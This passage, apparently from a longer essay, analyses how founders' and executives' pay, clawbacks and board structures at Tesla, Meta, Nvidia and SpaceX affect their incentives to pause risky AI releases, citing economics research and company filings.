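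This could improve the incentives of a manager who mainly owns options, but a founder already has an enormous amount to lose in a bankruptcy. Suppose releasing an untested AI system has a 99% chance of raising Tesla's value by 2% and a 1% chance of bankrupting it. The expected gain on Musk's $320 billion stake is

$320 billion × (0.99 × 2% − 1%), or about $3.1 billion

A pension of *D* would lower the founder's gain from the gamble by 1% of *D*, so the board would have to promise him about $314 billion to cancel the gain. Canceling the gain from the same gamble at Meta or Nvidia would also require a pension nearly as large as the founder's whole stake.

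A board could need much less if it replaced existing shares with debt, because this would also reduce the founder's gain from the risky release. Musk and Zuckerberg would be unlikely to agree because they would lose votes. Huang might find this easier to accept, but he would still have to give up much of his share in the success of a company he has led for more than thirty years.

Debt-like pay also protects lenders better than it protects the public. If an AI system seriously harmed people who couldn't successfully sue, the company might survive and the founder would still collect his pension.

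### Taking shares back after harm

*Clawback* rules let a company recover pay it has already awarded. Tesla can currently take back shares from Musk's 2025 award if a correction to its accounts shows he shouldn't have received them. The board could add serious safety failures as another reason to take shares back.

Unlike most changes to the award, this one might not need Musk's signature. He agreed that the award would be subject to any clawback policy Tesla later adopted, provided the policy didn't single him out. The board could therefore try to adopt a safety rule for all of Tesla's senior executives, including him. He might challenge it in court, but Tesla's directors seem better placed to impose this redesign than any of the others.

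Musk has not yet earned any tranches of his Tesla award, so he could lose only the chance to earn them. If Tesla reached $3 trillion and he had earned three tranches, he could lose about $55 billion in shares. Those shares wouldn't vest until 2033 or 2035, which would leave several years for any harm to become known.

Even a $55 billion clawback would give a founder only a limited incentive to prevent unlikely disasters. If the six-month pause lowered the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 1%, it would save Musk an expected $2.2 billion under the clawback rule but cost him $24 billion. Clawbacks work better against harms that a founder expects to happen and to be traced to him. They work poorly if he thinks the danger is negligible, which is how Huang describes the chance of AI ending the world by 2030.

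The board also has a blunter power over shares that Musk has earned but that haven't vested. Under the award, if he continually refused to follow the board's reasonable instructions, it could dismiss him for cause, and he would lose those shares. Directors could use this power to support an order to pause, but also to make him resume work that he thought was unsafe.

SpaceX could take back Musk's unearned award shares, and the votes attached to them, after a disaster. But he would still control the company through his other shares, and he would probably choose most of the directors who had to enforce the rule. Nvidia's board could enforce a clawback against Huang more easily, though it would recover little compared with his wealth.

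Meta can't take back shares that Zuckerberg owns outright, but he could place some of them in a trust that would give them to charity if Meta released a model that failed an agreed safety test. If he put in 1% of his stake, he would be risking $2.5 billion. This would be a credible sign that he cared about the test, as long as he didn't control the charity.

### When payment weakens a founder's own motive

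Paying a founder to pause might make him less willing to do it. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) models a person who does good for three reasons: he cares about the result, he may be rewarded, and he wants others to think he cares about the result rather than the reward. A larger reward makes it harder for others to tell why he acted, so he gets less credit for acting. Economists call this *crowding out* because the payment replaces some of his existing motivation.

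Suppose a pause would cost a founder $10 billion. He values the improvement in safety at $6 billion and the admiration he would receive at $5 billion, so he pauses with $1 billion to spare. The board then publicly offers him $1 billion for pausing, and half the admiration disappears because people suspect he did it for the bonus:

$6 billion + $2.5 billion + $1 billion = $9.5 billion

He now refuses to pause, so in this example a small reward is worse than none. The board would have to offer at least $1.5 billion to get him to pause at all, and more than $2.5 billion to make him more willing than he was without a bonus.

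The effect could be strong for founders because their pay is public. British directors surveyed by Edmans and colleagues thought reputation motivated chief executives almost as much as wanting to do the job well. Zuckerberg might be especially sensitive to the effect. If he held back a model while earning $1 a year, people could see that he was giving something up, but they would be much less sure if he had a $25 billion safety award.

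Musk has publicly accepted enormous pay awards for years, so another might do less damage to his reputation. A safety target could add to his motivation if he saw it as an achievement rather than a bribe.

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) describes another way a reward can backfire. If the person offering the reward knows more about the task, the offer can suggest that the task is unpleasant or that the other person can't be trusted to do it. A founder usually knows more about his AI systems than his directors do, so a bonus for pausing wouldn't tell him much about the danger. It could still suggest that the directors don't trust him to stop for the right reasons, which would matter a great deal to someone who sees safety as his mission.

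Both papers explain how crowding out could happen, but we can't tell from them how large the effect would be for Musk, Zuckerberg or Huang. If founders care little about what others think of their motives, a large enough payment would make pausing more attractive.

Boards could reduce the risk by removing penalties for caution instead of paying for it. If Tesla extended Musk's deadlines during a safety pause, he would receive nothing extra for stopping work on an unsafe robot. He would still lose money on his existing shares, so people would have good reason to believe he stopped because he thought it was right.

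## Paying the executives and directors around a founder

In the earlier example, Zuckerberg would lose about $7.5 billion, or 3% of his stake, if Meta alone paused its AI work for six months. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had $71 million of unvested Meta stock at the end of 2025. The same 3% fall would cost him about $2.1 million, slightly less than his $2.3 million cash bonus for that year. He would also lose money on his options and any shares he owns outright, but Meta's board could make up much of his loss with ordinary pay, which it could never do for Zuckerberg.

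Executives like Bosworth run the AI work day to day, and directors can question the founder about it. If pay influences these people, a board might affect a decision to pause without changing the founder's pay. At present, most of what they earn or own gains value when the company grows.

### Meta's bonuses and its 2026 option grant

The target bonus for Meta's senior executives is 200% of salary, up from 75% before 2025. The directors on the compensation committee decide the payout by judging the company's progress on four priorities, which include "Build awesome things" and "Make our business successful". According to Meta, none of the four has a numerical target or a fixed weight. For 2025 the committee paid 115% of the target, after considering results including 22% revenue growth and the rebuilding of Meta's AI program.

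One of the priorities is progress on societal issues related to the business, so the existing rules would let the committee reward executives for a safety pause. They would equally let it penalize them for a late product. But most of the executives' pay is stock. Bosworth's 2025 grant had a target value of $22 million and vests over four years as long as he stays. A pause wouldn't delay that vesting, though it could make the shares worth less.

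In March 2026 Meta added a much more aggressive incentive, making six executives eligible for stock options. Dey and Paul (2026), in *Meta Platforms dangles huge options tied to sixfold valuation in AI push*, report that these are the first options Meta has offered its top managers since it listed its shares. The six are the company's president, the finance, product, operations and legal chiefs, and Bosworth. A spokesperson confirmed to Mint that Zuckerberg receives none.

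The options come in seven tranches, with purchase prices from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12 a share. At the top price, Meta would be worth $9.46 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). If the share price reaches a tranche's purchase price by 14 February 2028, that tranche vests immediately. Otherwise it vests in instalments until August 2030, whatever the share price. All the options expire in March 2031.

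That expiry date makes a pause more expensive for these executives than Musk's ten-year deadline does for him. Meta's shares sold for about $631 on 30 November 2026, according to InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026). The shares would have to rise by about 14% a year to pass the lowest purchase price before the options expire, or by about 16% a year after a pause that held the price still for six months. For the highest purchase price, the same pause would raise the required growth from 51% to about 60% a year.

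Bosworth and two colleagues could each make $921 million from their options and the restricted stock that came with them if Meta reached the top price, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*. Awards like these are rare for executives below the CEO. They give the people who could slow Zuckerberg down a strong financial reason to want the same growth he does, and such options may also encourage them to take more risk. But the top price is so remote that the $71 million of ordinary stock may matter more in a decision about the next few months.

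### Nvidia's sales and profit targets

Nvidia ties executives' cash bonuses to annual revenue. It also grants them shares that depend on operating profit or on how its three-year return to shareholders compares with the rest of the S&P 500. Executives other than Huang also receive some stock just for staying. According to Nvidia (2026), the performance-related part of executives' pay is based entirely on financial goals, so none of it depends on safety. The following year's bonus plan again uses revenue, with a $4 million target bonus for Huang (Reuters, *Nvidia sets $4 million target cash bonus for CEO Huang*, 2026).

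Refusing to sell chips would count against all of these measures. Yet Nvidia caps the payouts, and in the year to January 2026 the company beat the goals for the maximum payout by a wide margin:

| Measure | Original goal for maximum payout | Goal after adjustment | Result | Fall that would still have earned the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190 billion | $160 billion | $215.9 billion | 26% |
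| Operating profit | $120 billion | $96 billion | $137.3 billion | 30% |

Nvidia's executives could have turned away a quarter of that year's sales on safety grounds and still received the maximum cash bonus. They couldn't have known this in advance, and their shares might have lost value. But once the company has passed the top goal, a capped bonus gives executives no reason to make another risky sale.

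Nvidia set a useful precedent when it automatically lowered the goals after the American government restricted exports of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. The board could extend this adjustment, like the allowance for outside events in Musk's Tesla award, to cover sales that the company itself refuses for safety reasons. It would need someone independent to confirm the reason, since executives might otherwise claim to have refused sales that they lost to weak demand.

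Even so, some of Nvidia's hired executives are now so rich that their pay has the same weakness as Huang's. Nvidia paid its general counsel, Timothy Teter, $14.3 million in 2025, and he owned 2.7 million shares, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Legal Chief’s Compensation Fell to $14.3 Million in 2025* (2026). At the market value of $4.8 trillion used earlier, those shares are worth about $530 million. A lasting 5% fall in the share price would cost him around $27 million, nearly twice his pay for the year.

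### Directors who have a lot to lose

The pay of Tesla's executives also depends heavily on the share price. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, had reported pay of $139.5 million for 2024, nearly all of it in stock and options. But the best evidence from Tesla is about its directors, because the lawsuit over Musk's 2018 award required them to explain their finances under oath.

Robyn Denholm, now Tesla's chair, sat on the committee that negotiated the award. She made about $280 million in 2021 and 2022 by selling some of the options she had received as a director, and at the trial she called it "life-changing". McCormick treated her pay as one reason to doubt her independence from Musk. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2024), a law firm, lists similar findings about her colleagues. The committee's chair had $75 million invested in Musk's other companies, and 44% of another member's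 wealth had come from Musk's businesses.

A director in that position could lose far more by angering the founder than by approving a bad decision. The trial didn't establish that Denholm would have bargained harder if Tesla had paid her less, and she may have agreed with Musk. In 2023 Tesla's directors agreed to return about $735 million in cash and options to settle a separate lawsuit over the size of their own pay.

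Nvidia pays its outside directors much less, with a target of $340,000 a year, three-quarters of it in stock. But some of them own very large stakes because they invested early or have served for decades. Mark Stevens, who sits on the compensation committee, holds 34 million shares, worth about $6.7 billion. John Dabiri, a scientist, holds fewer than 15,000, worth about $2.9 million. If refusing a large customer cut Nvidia's value by 5%, Stevens would lose about $340 million and Dabiri about $150,000.

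Cutting directors' fees would hardly affect Stevens, whose shares give him a reason to oppose a pause. Dabiri would lose less from the fall than he earns in a year as a director, so he has more reason to care about keeping his seat. A board that wanted a stronger check on Huang could have directors with small shareholdings review safety decisions for a fixed fee. These directors would still need enough technical knowledge to disagree with him.

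### Whether safety-linked pay changes what executives do

Microsoft has tried something close to paying executives for AI safety. In April 2024 a government review board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a break-in that exposed American officials' email. The following month the company said part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress on security. For the year beginning that July, its board based a third of the individual-performance part of their bonuses on security.

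Satya Nadella, the chief executive, also asked the board to reduce his bonus for the year just ended, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. The reduction equaled about 7% of his total reported pay, which still rose sharply from the year before, to $79.1 million.

By September 2024 Microsoft said it had the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time on security. The pay change probably wasn't the main cause. Microsoft had started the program in November 2023, months before it mentioned pay, and it was under pressure from the government and its customers. It had also made security part of every employee's performance review. The bonus may have helped keep executives' attention on the work, but there is no comparable case without the bonus to test this against.

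Larger studies cover environmental and social targets. *Corporate Governance and the Rise of Integrating Corporate Social Responsibility Criteria in Executive Compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) uses data on S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013, when the share with such targets rose from 12% to 37%. After companies adopted the targets, their emissions fell and their green technology patents increased. *Executive Compensation Tied to ESG Performance* (Cohen, Kadach and colleagues, 2023) covers thousands of companies in 21 countries and also reports that emissions tended to fall at companies with these targets.

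This is moderate evidence that such targets work. A board that adopts an emissions target has probably already decided to cut emissions, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Emissions are also much easier to measure than the chance that an AI model will cause a disaster.

A safety bonus based on how often accidents happen can pay out even after a rare disaster. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. The company still paid its executives two-thirds of the maximum safety bonus for that year, because the formula gave weight to its low overall accident rate. It told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety. The executives gave the bonuses away after a public outcry. An AI company could make the same mistake if it based safety bonuses on the number of minor incidents.

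Giving executives more stock isn't a reliable substitute. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared nearly 100 American banks and found that those whose chief executives had stronger share-based incentives in 2006 did no better in the financial crisis. Some results suggest they did worse. Most of the chief executives hadn't sold their shares in anticipation of the crisis, and on average they lost about $30 million.

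Those losses suggest that many of them didn't see the danger coming. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) gives a less forgiving account. It found that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers had together taken out more than $2 billion before the banks collapsed. Either way, large shareholdings did not make bankers cautious enough.

### How these people could bring about a pause

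Executives can influence a pause most easily through what they tell the founder. Zuckerberg can't check every test himself, so he depends on Bosworth and others much as shareholders depend on him. If they report that a model needs another two months of work, he may accept that without thinking of it as a pause. An executive who expects to lose money from a delay has a reason to make the test results sound better than they are.

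Someone who disagrees with the founder could go to the directors. This should be easiest at Nvidia, where the independent directors meet every quarter without Huang and the lead director, Stephen Neal, can require the board to consider a risk. At Meta, Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive.

An executive could also refuse to approve a release. This would be most effective if company rules required that executive's signature, because the founder would have to break or change the rules to go ahead. The board could make refusing easier by guaranteeing the executive's bonus for the year. At Meta that would cost about $2 million, a tiny fraction of any payment that might sway Zuckerberg.

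Resigning is more expensive. Bosworth would have given up $71 million of unvested stock if he had left at the end of 2025. Meta cancelled the unvested shares of John Hegeman, its former chief revenue officer, when he left. A rival might make leaving easier by replacing most of what an executive gave up. But losing $71 million would also make a resignation a much more convincing warning. Boards could let executives keep their unvested stock if they resign over a safety objection that an independent reviewer considers serious, though this would make the resignation a weaker signal.

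Such power can work against directors, as it did at OpenAI in November 2023. The nonprofit board, whose independent members owned no shares in the company, dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale, but they may also have been loyal to Altman or angry at how the board had acted. Having no financial stake left the independent directors free to challenge a founder, but they needed the staff's support to make his dismissal last.

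### When the founder can overrule them

Zuckerberg recommends the other executives' pay to Meta's compensation committee, and Huang does the same at Nvidia. The committees make the final decision, but an executive who blocks a release is still challenging the person who recommends their next award. Nvidia's executives have no severance agreements, so an executive Huang dismissed could lose a large amount of unvested stock.

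Zuckerberg's votes also limit how far Meta's directors can resist him. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026) reports that in October 2026 companies holding his shares, with 56.1% of the votes, approved the new nonvoting shares in writing, without a shareholder meeting. A committee of independent directors had recommended the change first, but Zuckerberg could replace directors who refused him, as Musk could at SpaceX.

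An executive at either company could therefore delay a release for weeks, and perhaps persuade the founder that the danger was real. If the founder remained unconvinced, he could replace the executive with someone who would approve the release. Finding a replacement would take time, and the new person might lack the engineers' trust, so a respected executive has more influence than the formal rules suggest. Nvidia's directors have much more power, since Huang can't outvote the other shareholders. If they agreed that a sale was unsafe, they could stop it even if he objected, although several of them would lose a fortune if the share price fell.
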